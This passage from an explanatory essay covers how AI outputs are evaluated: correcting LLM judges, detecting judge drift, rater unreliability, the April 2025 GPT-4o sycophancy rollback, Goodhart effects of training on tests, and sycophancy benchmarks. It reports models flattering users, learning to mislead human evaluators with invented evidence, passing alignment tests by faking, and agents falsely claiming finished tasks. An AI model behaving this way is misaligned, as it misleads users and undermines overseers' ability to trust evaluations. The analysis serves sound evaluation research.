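corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, 136 of 140 in the example, or 97%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, 40 of 60, or 67%. The formula gives 73%, close to the earlier answer.

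Suppose a new version of the product is worse, and people would pass only half its outputs. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would pass 65%. Subtracting the old 8 points gives 57%, which is still too high, while the formula from Lee and colleagues gives the correct 50%. The raw pass rates would also understate the decline, showing a fall of only 15 points when real quality fell by 23.

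This formula is less reliable with small samples, and the specificity here was estimated from just 60 outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot sample, then grading more of whichever kind, good or bad, contributes more uncertainty. A bigger problem arises if the new version's mistakes are harder to spot, because the judge's specificity then changes too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its own diagnostics would not detect such a mismatch, so it is safest to collect new human grades whenever the system changes much.

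The grades that EvalGen collects would not suit either correction. They don't come from a random sample, and EvalGen has already used them to pick the checks that agree with them best, so they would make the judge look better than it is. A developer needs separate grades for the correction, just as validation needs judgements kept out of training.

Criteria drift is also a problem because the margin of error is calculated as if the human grades were correct. If the graders in the example changed their minds about ten outputs, all in the same direction, the corrected rate would move by five points, which is more than the stated margin.

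### Reversing the rubric

A judge may also give too little weight to the criterion it is supposed to apply. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They took 1,000 conversations, each with one answer from the model Gemma and one from LLaMA, and had a third model rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. The answers stayed the same, so the verdict should have flipped every time, but the judge changed it in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

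In most of the failures, the judge ruled that the answer met neither the original criterion nor its opposite. This happened for 82% of Gemma's answers. Some of these verdicts may be right, because an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives a wrong dose". The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but it is hard to write an exact opposite for every medical criterion.

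Their other experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each of 493 pairs, a model wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. It passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the formula above, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It is about 0.64 for the judge in the worked example and 0.20 for this one.

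The judge in both experiments was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model far weaker than the best current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform as judge. The test is cheap, and a developer could run it on any judge before paying for human grades.

### What teams do in practice

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Among survey respondents with a deployed or pilot system, 74% said that people check its outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 39% used both. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so the 74% figure could easily be 15 points off, and the survey probably over-represents the researchers' professional networks.

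In the interviews, every team that used a model judge also used human reviewers. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts received the low-confidence cases along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is important because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence score is high.

Cost is the most obvious reason to use an automatic judge, but there are others. Dietz points out that even trained experts tire, grade inconsistently and miss details, while a model can apply the same criteria to every output and repeat the grading later. Some of EvalGen's users trusted code more than themselves on matters such as word counts. An automatic judge can also read every output. If one output in a thousand contains a serious fault, 10,000 outputs will contain about ten such faults, but a random sample of 200 will miss them all about 82% of the time.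 A judge that flags even half of them gives reviewers about five to examine.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta that relies on both an automatic judge and human grading. The agents answer customers on behalf of businesses, and when a conversation fails, Meta needs to know whether the model was at fault or the business had never supplied the information. User ratings would be a poor guide because few people leave them, and because users can like a change that turns out badly, as they did with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

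A reviewer and the judge label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, the label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions. Hiding the judge's verdict from the first reviewer prevents the rubber-stamping that Dietz describes. A disagreement can lead Meta to correct a label, retrain a reviewer, rewrite the guidelines or revise the judge. Meta adds the settled cases to reference sets, which it keeps renewing and also uses to test its reviewers without warning.

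Luo and Gao also score judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which they call the net detection rate. When they first audited a judge that had been in production for over a year, its rate for spotting failures of the model was −0.022, no better than chance, although tests of its individual components had all looked acceptable. Over three further audits the rate rose to 0.550, compared with 0.611 for human reviewers who had the judge's help. The judge did better than the assisted reviewers at spotting missing business information (0.686 against 0.553), perhaps because that task involves methodically checking a catalogue.

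The automatic judge and human reviewers together did better than either alone at deciding whether an agent had completed the customer's task. For one agent, the judge alone was right 75.6% of the time, reviewers alone 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%. For another, the judge and reviewers were each right 75.0% of the time alone, and the two together 81.7%. These figures come from one company's own operations and have no confidence intervals. The guidelines, reviewers and judge all changed during the period, so nobody can say which change produced the improvement.

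The gains later levelled off, and then the reviewers' labels agreed with the audit on every measure. Luo and Gao take this to mean that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not that the reviewers were perfectly accurate. They say that no one should report a detection rate for the reviewers after that point.

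## Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Meta's audits compare one person's verdict with another's, but people can also disagree with their own earlier verdict on the same material. Shankar and colleagues saw criteria change within a single grading session. For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, a team at Duke University looked for changes over several weeks by asking 63 active researchers from six departments, including computer science and sociology, to rate research ideas in two waves.

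Each participant rated seven ideas per wave. Six came from an AI system that had read summaries of published papers. The seventh came from a real paper close to the participant's field but written by someone else, and it was the same in both waves. The team gave all seven ideas the same format, shuffled them, and did not tell participants that one would repeat. Participants gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and also scored it on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity. With 63 participants and two waves, this produced 7,938 ratings. The median gap between waves was 23 days.

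### How far to trust one person's change of score

The team measured how well the two overall scores for the repeated idea matched, using the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it in general terms as a ratio of variances, where variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is:

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

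In the Duke study, the ICC is the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between participants rather than from changes between the waves. It would be 1 if everyone had given the same score twice. Researchers often regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent. The Duke figure was 0.586 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.76), so changes between waves made up about 41% of the variance.

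Even 0.586 may overstate how well the ratings pick out good ideas. Participants in different fields rated different repeated ideas, so a consistently generous rater adds to the lasting differences between ratings just as an unusually good idea does.

The typical error in a single rating, called the standard error of measurement, was 1.585 points. A change between two ratings contains two such errors. The smallest change that stands out from the noise with 95% confidence, the minimal detectable change, is therefore

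1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.39 points

A scientist who gives an idea 4 points in March and 7 in April may not have changed their mind, because ratings this noisy could easily rise three points by chance. A five-point rise, such as from 3 to 8, would pass the threshold.

Ratings on the separate criteria were no more reliable. The team measured them with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was highest for acceptability (whether an idea is socially and legally acceptable), at 0.63, and lowest for clarity, at 0.28.

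### Noise or drift

The paper's title says that judgement drifts, which suggests movement in a particular direction. The repeated idea's overall score rose by 0.44 points on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero.

An average can reveal a smaller shift than one person's scores, because individual errors partly cancel out. *Measurement properties of the USER-Participation Restriction subscale*, which tests questionnaires for rehabilitation patients, divides the individual threshold by the square root of the number of people. For the Duke study this gives 4.39 / √63, or about 0.55 points, which is more than the observed rise of 0.44. The study would have needed about 100 participants for that rise to reach the threshold.

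The Duke team repeated the analysis under seven rules for removing outliers. The average rise stayed between 0.31 and 0.48 points, but only one rule, which removed three people, made it statistically significant. The ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74. It tends to increase when outliers are removed, because the rules remove the people whose scores changed most.

Comparing two versions of the ICC can also reveal drift. The absolute agreement version, which the Duke team used, counts a shift shared by everyone as disagreement, while the consistency version ignores it. If three people score their ideas 3, 5 and 7 and later 4, 6 and 8, the consistency ICC is 1 and the agreement ICC is 0.89. Liljequist and colleagues treat a gap between the two versions as a sign of systematic error. The Duke paper's figures imply a consistency ICC of about 0.59, almost the same as its agreement ICC. The shared rise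 accounts for about 2% of the unwanted variance, and the rest comes from individuals moving up or down by different amounts.

The data therefore show much more clearly that the ratings were unreliable than that they shifted in one direction. Some participants may have changed their minds, in opposite directions, but two ratings per person are not enough to distinguish this from careless scoring.

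This difference affects when a developer should collect new ratings. If people's standards move steadily, old ratings go out of date and the developer needs fresh ones on a schedule. If the ratings are only noisy, old ones are as good as new ones, and the developer can reduce the noise by averaging several ratings of each idea. If the errors are independent, averaging two ratings would raise the reliability from 0.59 to about 0.74, and averaging four would raise it to 0.85. A developer who mistakes noise for drift might retune a system after every wave of ratings, each time fitting it to that wave's errors.

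A study could separate noise from drift by asking some people again after a day and others after several months. Disagreement after a day would be mostly noise, although people might remember their first answers. Any extra disagreement after months would suggest drift. In the Duke study, the length of the gap did not significantly predict the scores, but half of the gaps were between 9 and 35 days, which leaves slower changes untested.

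### What stayed the same

The team also fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the eight criterion scores, to estimate how much each criterion counted. None of the weights changed significantly between waves.

If the weights hold steady while general leniency changes, a developer can correct for the change with a few repeated items. If the weights change, the developer needs new ratings of many different ideas. The Duke result favours using a few repeated items, but the regression estimates one set of weights for the whole group, so individual changes could cancel out. People may also form an overall impression first and let it influence their rating on every criterion, which would make the weights look stable. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that people evaluating chatbot answers often conflated criteria such as correctness and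 relevance.

### The tuned evaluator

The Duke team also wanted to know whether tuning an AI system to one wave of ratings would produce a lasting improvement. Its system generated 100 ideas for each participant. A language model, the evaluator, scored each idea on the eight criteria, and a weighted sum of these scores determined which six the participant saw.

For the first wave, the team chose the weights itself. It gave a quarter of the total to paradigm relatedness, which is how far an idea departs from established thinking. This criterion had no detectable effect on the overall score in the participants' ratings, so those ratings could be used to improve the evaluator.

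After the first wave, the team adjusted the evaluator's score on each criterion to match human scores more closely, then fit new weights to the human ratings. The correlation between the evaluator's scores and the first-wave ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.32. The tuned evaluator picked six ideas per participant from the same pool for the second wave.

Participants rated the new selection 0.29 points higher than the old one. Many studies would stop there and report an improvement, but the repeated idea makes a correction possible. With invented numbers, suppose the AI ideas average 5.0 points in the first wave and 5.6 in the second, while the repeated idea goes from 6.0 to 6.4. The repeated idea is no better than before, so 0.4 points of the rise come from more generous scoring. The tuning gets credit for the other 0.2:

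(5.6 − 5.0) − (6.4 − 6.0) = 0.2

In the real data, the repeated idea's rating rose by 0.44 points and the AI ideas' ratings rose by 0.29, so the corrected change is about −0.15 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.77 to 0.45. In another analysis in the paper, the repeated idea rose by 0.61 and the corrected change was −0.33, with an interval that also includes zero.

The Duke team concludes that the gain was transient, but the data support only the weaker conclusion that the study could not confirm a gain. The interval still includes improvements larger than the uncorrected 0.29, partly because the correction relies on a noisy measure, one repeated idea per person.

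Drift is only one possible reason for a disappointing result. A correlation of 0.32 is weak, so the tuned evaluator may have been poor at choosing ideas. On average, 2.78 of the six ideas were the same in both waves, which left limited room for improvement. Participants may also have liked the repeated idea more because it was familiar, in which case the subtraction takes too much away from AI ideas they had never seen. The team says that it cannot rule out familiarity and that more repeated ideas per person would reduce the noise.

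### Has the product changed, or the judge?

Automatic judges can change too, for instance when the provider updates the underlying model. Repeated items are easier to use with a model than with people, because a model can rescore hundreds of them without remembering its earlier answers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this rescoring to help teams find out whether their product's scores are falling because the product has got worse or because the judge has become stricter.

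Li's monitoring system has two judges. A cheap model scores everything the product writes, and a stronger model scores a sample, 30% in the main tests. The cheap judge can't show whether the strong one has changed, so Li uses anchors, which are reference items that people rated before monitoring began. In the main tests, the strong judge rescores one of 200 anchors, chosen at random, after every fifth new item. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings moves, the judge must have changed.

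The system has to check for this continually without raising too many false alarms. Li uses a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each rescored anchor by

e = 1 + λ(q₀ − g)

Here g is the new gap, rescaled so that 0.5 means the judge and the human agree, q₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before g is known. If q₀ is 0.5, λ is 1 and g is 0.4, the stake grows by 10%, and it would pass 100 after 49 such results in a row. The stake in this bet tends to grow when the judge has become harsher, and a second bet with the sign reversed does the same when the judge has become more lenient.

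If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the stake then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often anyone looks. Five criteria and two directions make ten such tests, so the chance of any false alarm about the judge is at most 10%. In Li's simulations with no change in the judge, the false alarm rate was 3%. An ordinary statistical test, rerun after every rescored anchor, raised a false alarm in 75% of the same simulations on assistant replies.

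A similar test checks the product's scores for a decline. If only one alarm sounds, that alarm determines the verdict. If both sound, the system attributes the decline to the judge unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of items after the product alarm. Li calls this number the guard window.

The 10% limit covers the mistake of blaming the judge when only the product has changed, but not the opposite mistake of blaming the product when only the judge has changed. A harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may sound long before the anchor alarm. Li claims in the conclusion that the method guarantees against this mistake too, but the proofs show only that a longer guard window or more anchor checks make it less likely.

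Li tested the method on assistant replies and on summaries, with 60 simulated runs for each setting. The table covers runs in which only the judge changed, so every verdict against the product is wrong.

| Change to the judge | Anchors | Guard window | Product wrongly blamed, replies | Product wrongly blamed, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter scoring prompt | 200, one every 5 items | 50 items | 10 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
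| Stricter scoring prompt | 200, one every 5 items | 300 items | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Artificial drop of 0.25 | 200, one every 5 items | 50 items | 0 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Artificial drop of 0.25 | 50, one every 20 items | 50 items | 48 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The last row shows that too few anchor checks can lead the team to a confident but wrong diagnosis, which can be worse than a missed alarm. Results were better for summaries under the stricter prompt because their scores fell further, and a larger change is easier to diagnose.

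Li also replaced the judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the system detected the change in all 60 runs on replies and 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. It never attributed the change to the product, but this is a weak test because the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

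When the product and the judge change together, the system is designed to attribute the change to the judge. With the stricter prompt and the longer guard window, it did so in 53 of 60 such runs on replies. A team that stopped investigating there would miss a real decline in its product, so it needs to fix the judge and then check the product again.

The human ratings of the anchors also go out of date. Old ratings can't cause a false alarm by themselves, because the starting gap and every later gap use the same ratings. But if people's standards have changed since the ratings were collected, the ratings no longer show whether a changed judge is better or worse. Li recommends having people rate the anchors again periodically. The Duke results suggest collecting several new ratings for each anchor, since a single one could differ from the old rating by several points out of ten through noise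 alone.

A team that finds its judge has changed must also decide what to do about the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on fixed anchors before it scores anything important. If the scores have all shifted together, the team can adjust them. If items have changed places in the ranking, no overall adjustment will restore the old order, so the team has to rescore them. If the new judge can no longer tell the items apart, the team should withhold the judge's scores. When Li switched between Gemini models, scores for the verbosity of replies rose by 0.07 on average, but the correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.46. Subtracting 0.07 would restore the average but leave many replies with quite different scores.

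## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

Averaging many ratings removes random noise, but not a bias that most raters share. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, after users in a small trial had liked the new version. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw the update because it had made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right.

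The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published a week after the release. The model praised people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a rare effect could have reached many of them.

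### How the update passed its reviews

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each response. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The developers decide how much weight each signal gets. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

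OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's café. The main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a gushing one 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward counts for a fifth as much as the main one, the candid reply has the higher total, 0.88 to 0.68. If the two count equally, the gushing reply does, 1.4 to 1.2.

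OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes the changes one at a time. The thumbs data probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

Most of the checks before launch looked good. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers, and use of the product suggested that they liked it.

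Experienced model designers also talked to the model to catch problems that might not show up in the metrics. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague unease among its experts. It launched the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

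OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so the incident can't show how much weight such unease usually deserves, even though the testers' unease in this case looks decisive in hindsight.

OpenAI promised to consider stopping a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measure or a tester's impression. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, rely more on hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks just after reading a reply, but a user whom ChatGPT encouraged to quit a job may think differently a month later.

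### Selecting with a test and training on it

OpenAI used users' approval both as a reward in training and as evidence for the launch. It collected new ratings for the A/B test, which guards against a model that has only fitted the quirks of the old ratings, but not against a bias that most users share. If people tend to like flattery, a model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will keep getting them in the test, whether it has become more useful or only more agreeable.

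This is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Goodhart's wording and gives the better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The researcher Matt MacDermott gives an example of how much the timing of a test matters. Suppose one model in ten is aligned, meaning here it has the goals its developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks a training method at random, trains a model and tests it only at the end. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and tries another method.

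Of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after someone has seen the evidence,

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

Suppose the developer instead rewards the model during training for passing the test. In MacDermott's example the test is easy to game, because a tiny change to the parameters turns any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training will probably make that change before it gives the model better goals. Almost all the misaligned models then pass along with the aligned ones, so a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being aligned. MacDermott considers this likely but not certain, since it depends on the path training takes.

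The same contrast appears if someone wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Asking strangers on the street to translate "I want a million pounds" into French works well. But if a poster announces the question first, people who don't speak French can look up the answer.

Bayes' rule is easier to adapt to other cases when it uses odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

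In MacDermott's example the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio of pass rates is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the odds after a pass are even. Training on the test pushes the ratio down towards 1, at which point the developer learns nothing from a pass.

The 50% figure depends on generous assumptions. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, or about a 2% chance. More tests would help if their errors were independent.

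Failures may also be correlated. The example treats each training method as a separate draw, but methods come from the same research community and could all fail for the same reason. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, in which case 20% of models are aligned, or so hard that none are. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh has only about a 19% chance of being aligned, because ten failures in a row suggest that alignment is hard and that the pass is false.

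Selection can also become a kind of training. MacDermott accepts that real developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next, and often aim for the highest score instead of stopping once a model passes. They can overfit to a test this way, though usually much less than by training on it directly.

One reply to MacDermott disputes the general lesson that a good test should stay out of training. Training on a test may make it less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models. Suppose it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, while aligned models go from being nine times as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test to only twice as likely. The odds that a model is aligned are then 2 to 3 before the test and 4 to 3 after a pass. That is a 57% chance, compared with 50% when the test is used only for selection.

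According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, before a model's values have settled and before it is capable enough to pass by faking. Failures are also expensive, because each one means discarding a training run. A developer who can afford only one run gains little from a test that might show they need to start again. The reply recommends using some runs to find out which training methods work, since a test that nobody has trained on is most useful for that.

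Passing a test can be evidence that a model is misaligned, if misaligned models pass it more often than aligned ones. User approval may have become such a test for GPT-4o. Suppose a better update wins an A/B test 60% of the time and a merely more sycophantic one wins 90% of the time. After a win, a developer who had thought the two equally likely should lower the chance that the update is better to 40%. A win counts against an update only if users in a short trial reward flattery more than improvement, and OpenAI has not published figures that would show the real rates.

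### Does training on approval mislead evaluators?

A test can also lose its value when the people applying it get worse at spotting mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happened when they trained two small language models to win human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Both tasks had known solutions, so the team could check whether the work people approved was correct.

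The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the answers, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models. For the programs, the team rewarded passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

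RLHF barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the outputs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

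The last column covers only the problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. It corresponds to the denominator of the odds formula, the chance that a bad output passes. The evaluators spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they had not become lazy. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Faulty programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

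The result influenced later discussion of RLHF, but it now looks less general. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports from an inspection of the training code that each passage was cut off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, what remained was not enough for the language model to determine the right answer, so it could not learn to be right. The reward models never saw the passage and could not have recognised a right answer, so training could reward little except sounding convincing.

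Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They used a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but again withheld most of the text, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study, so they have not shown how people would judge the corrected model's mistakes. They found milder problems of the same kind with the programs, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short.

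The original team told Chandna and colleagues that the limits were deliberate, because people who evaluate answers often can't read a long source either. That is true of some real situations, but the paper had presented its setup as ordinary RLHF. Its results are better evidence of what happens when nobody who gives the reward can check the answer. When the full passage was available, the model earned more reward by becoming more accurate.

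Many ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up can't check the answer, because they asked about something they didn't know. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has led real products to mislead people. They are less sure that the standard practice of training on annotators' ratings does the same, because they think it may reward misleading answers much less.

It is also unclear how much of a model's sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and unable to separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each copy, which gave nine comparisons.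 Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example replies, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

Developers who want less sycophancy therefore need to look at their example replies as well as their ratings. However, the result does not rule out the thumbs-up data as a cause, because the three models learned from prepared pairs of better and worse responses. None of the comparisons included an added reward for pleasing the users of a live product.

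### Public votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, asks the public to compare answers instead of rating them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use. Beating a strong opponent raises a model's score more than beating a weak one, and Arena can rank two models that have never been compared directly. The votes also depend on how the answers are presented. When LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists, the ranking changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts with a version of GPT-4o.

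Singh and colleagues, some of whom worked for a company with models on the leaderboard, found that Arena had let certain developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest of several noisy scores rewards luck. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Training on Arena data also raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related benchmark. Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error and that the benchmark uses an automatic judge, not human votes. It estimated that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points, an advantage that disappears as new votes arrive. New votes do remove the effect of luck, but not any advantage from suiting voters' tastes. The Decoder quotes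 Arena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions of a model privately, but a released model's score is marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also gives developers conversations from the private tests to improve their models, so the same public can both supply training data and judge the resulting models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made a correction in May 2026 for voters' bias towards the answer on the left, which had appeared in one new source of votes. Since June, Arena has also ranked agents by what happens in real sessions, including how often users retry or express disapproval. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions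 and deceptive claims to have finished a task.

### Measuring sycophancy

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the April update. Researchers had already built sycophancy tests, and have built more since, but the tests measure different things. The table describes the three that Yang and colleagues used and gives the scores of their three fully trained models.

| Test | What the model faces | What counts as sycophancy | Scores |
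|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | A user's background and opinions, then a choice between two positions | Choosing the user's side | 92–94% |
| SycEval | Increasingly forceful objections to a correct answer | Switching to a wrong answer | 43–68% |
| ELEPHANT | Requests for advice and accounts of personal disputes | Reassuring the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise | 74–87% |

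The percentages are not directly comparable. In the Perez test, a model that picked a side at random would agree with the user half the time. SycEval uses only questions with correct answers, which makes its scores easier to interpret but leaves out most personal advice. ELEPHANT counts behaviour that can be appropriate, such as reassuring someone. One part of it avoids this problem by describing the same dispute from each person's side. A model that tells both people they are not at fault is siding with whoever is asking.

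Small changes in wording can also affect the scores. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed a model's answer 46% of the time, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Other work it cites found that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed how sycophantic a model appeared. It also notes the concern that researchers usually rely on an automatic judge without checking whether people see the same behaviour as sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a benchmark that records how soon and how often a model changes its position under pressure in longer conversations.

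*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) started from human judgement instead. It developed eight items for people to rate from 1 to 5, and only then used language models to apply them to 838 conversations between people and chatbots. The conversations averaged ten exchanges, so the ratings could reflect flattery that builds up gradually.

Tests with prepared prompts can't show how often sycophancy occurs in normal use. In a study quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic estimated how often it occurs when people ask its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked signs such as whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise matched the merit of an idea. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An average for the whole product could therefore hide a problem in the conversations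 where few people can check the reply. These figures also depend on the classifier, but people could judge a sample of the conversations to estimate its errors and correct for them.

An audit of Google's models shows why a human sample may not settle the matter. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) put 350 prompts to eight versions of Gemini from three generations and collected 8,830 responses. One of the eight, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scored the responses, including its own, for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5. Without special instructions, the average was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. Responses to requests for praise scored highest, at 3.27, compared with 1.72 for requests to help with something unethical. A short instruction to put truth above agreement reduced the score for praise to 1.28.

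The judge also gave each response a pass or fail according to whether the model had refused or complied, and this verdict explained only 29% of the variation in the sycophancy scores. One user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked the model to call it a breakthrough. The model did so and called the user a visionary. The judge gave this reply the maximum sycophancy score but still passed it. Many of Keough's prompts contain no harmful request, so the model has nothing to refuse. Safety tests that check for help with malicious requests, as OpenAI's mostly did in 2025, would also miss this sycophancy.

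To check the judge, Keough and four other people rated 73 of the responses. They agreed only moderately on whether a response was sycophantic, with an average kappa of 0.58. That average excludes one pair of raters because one of them gave the same verdict every time, and including the pair lowers it to 0.52. On the five-point scale, the average kappa was 0.21, barely above what most researchers would call poor. The sample over-represented responses on which the judge's votes had varied, so agreement might be higher on ordinary ones. The panel was hardly neutral, however, since three of the five raters were members of Keough's family and they had not been blinded to what the study was trying to show.

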